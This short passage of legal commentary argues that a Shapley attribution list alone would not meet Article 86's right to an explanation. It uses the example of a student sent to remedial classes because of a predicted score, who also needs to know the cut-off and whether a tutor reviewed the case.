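A Shapley list alone would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it could supply some of the main elements of a decision but nothing about the system's role in it. If a college sends the learner with a predicted score of 50 to compulsory remedial classes, the learner also needs to know that the cut-off was 54, whether a tutor reviewed the case and, if so, what the tutor considered besides the prediction.
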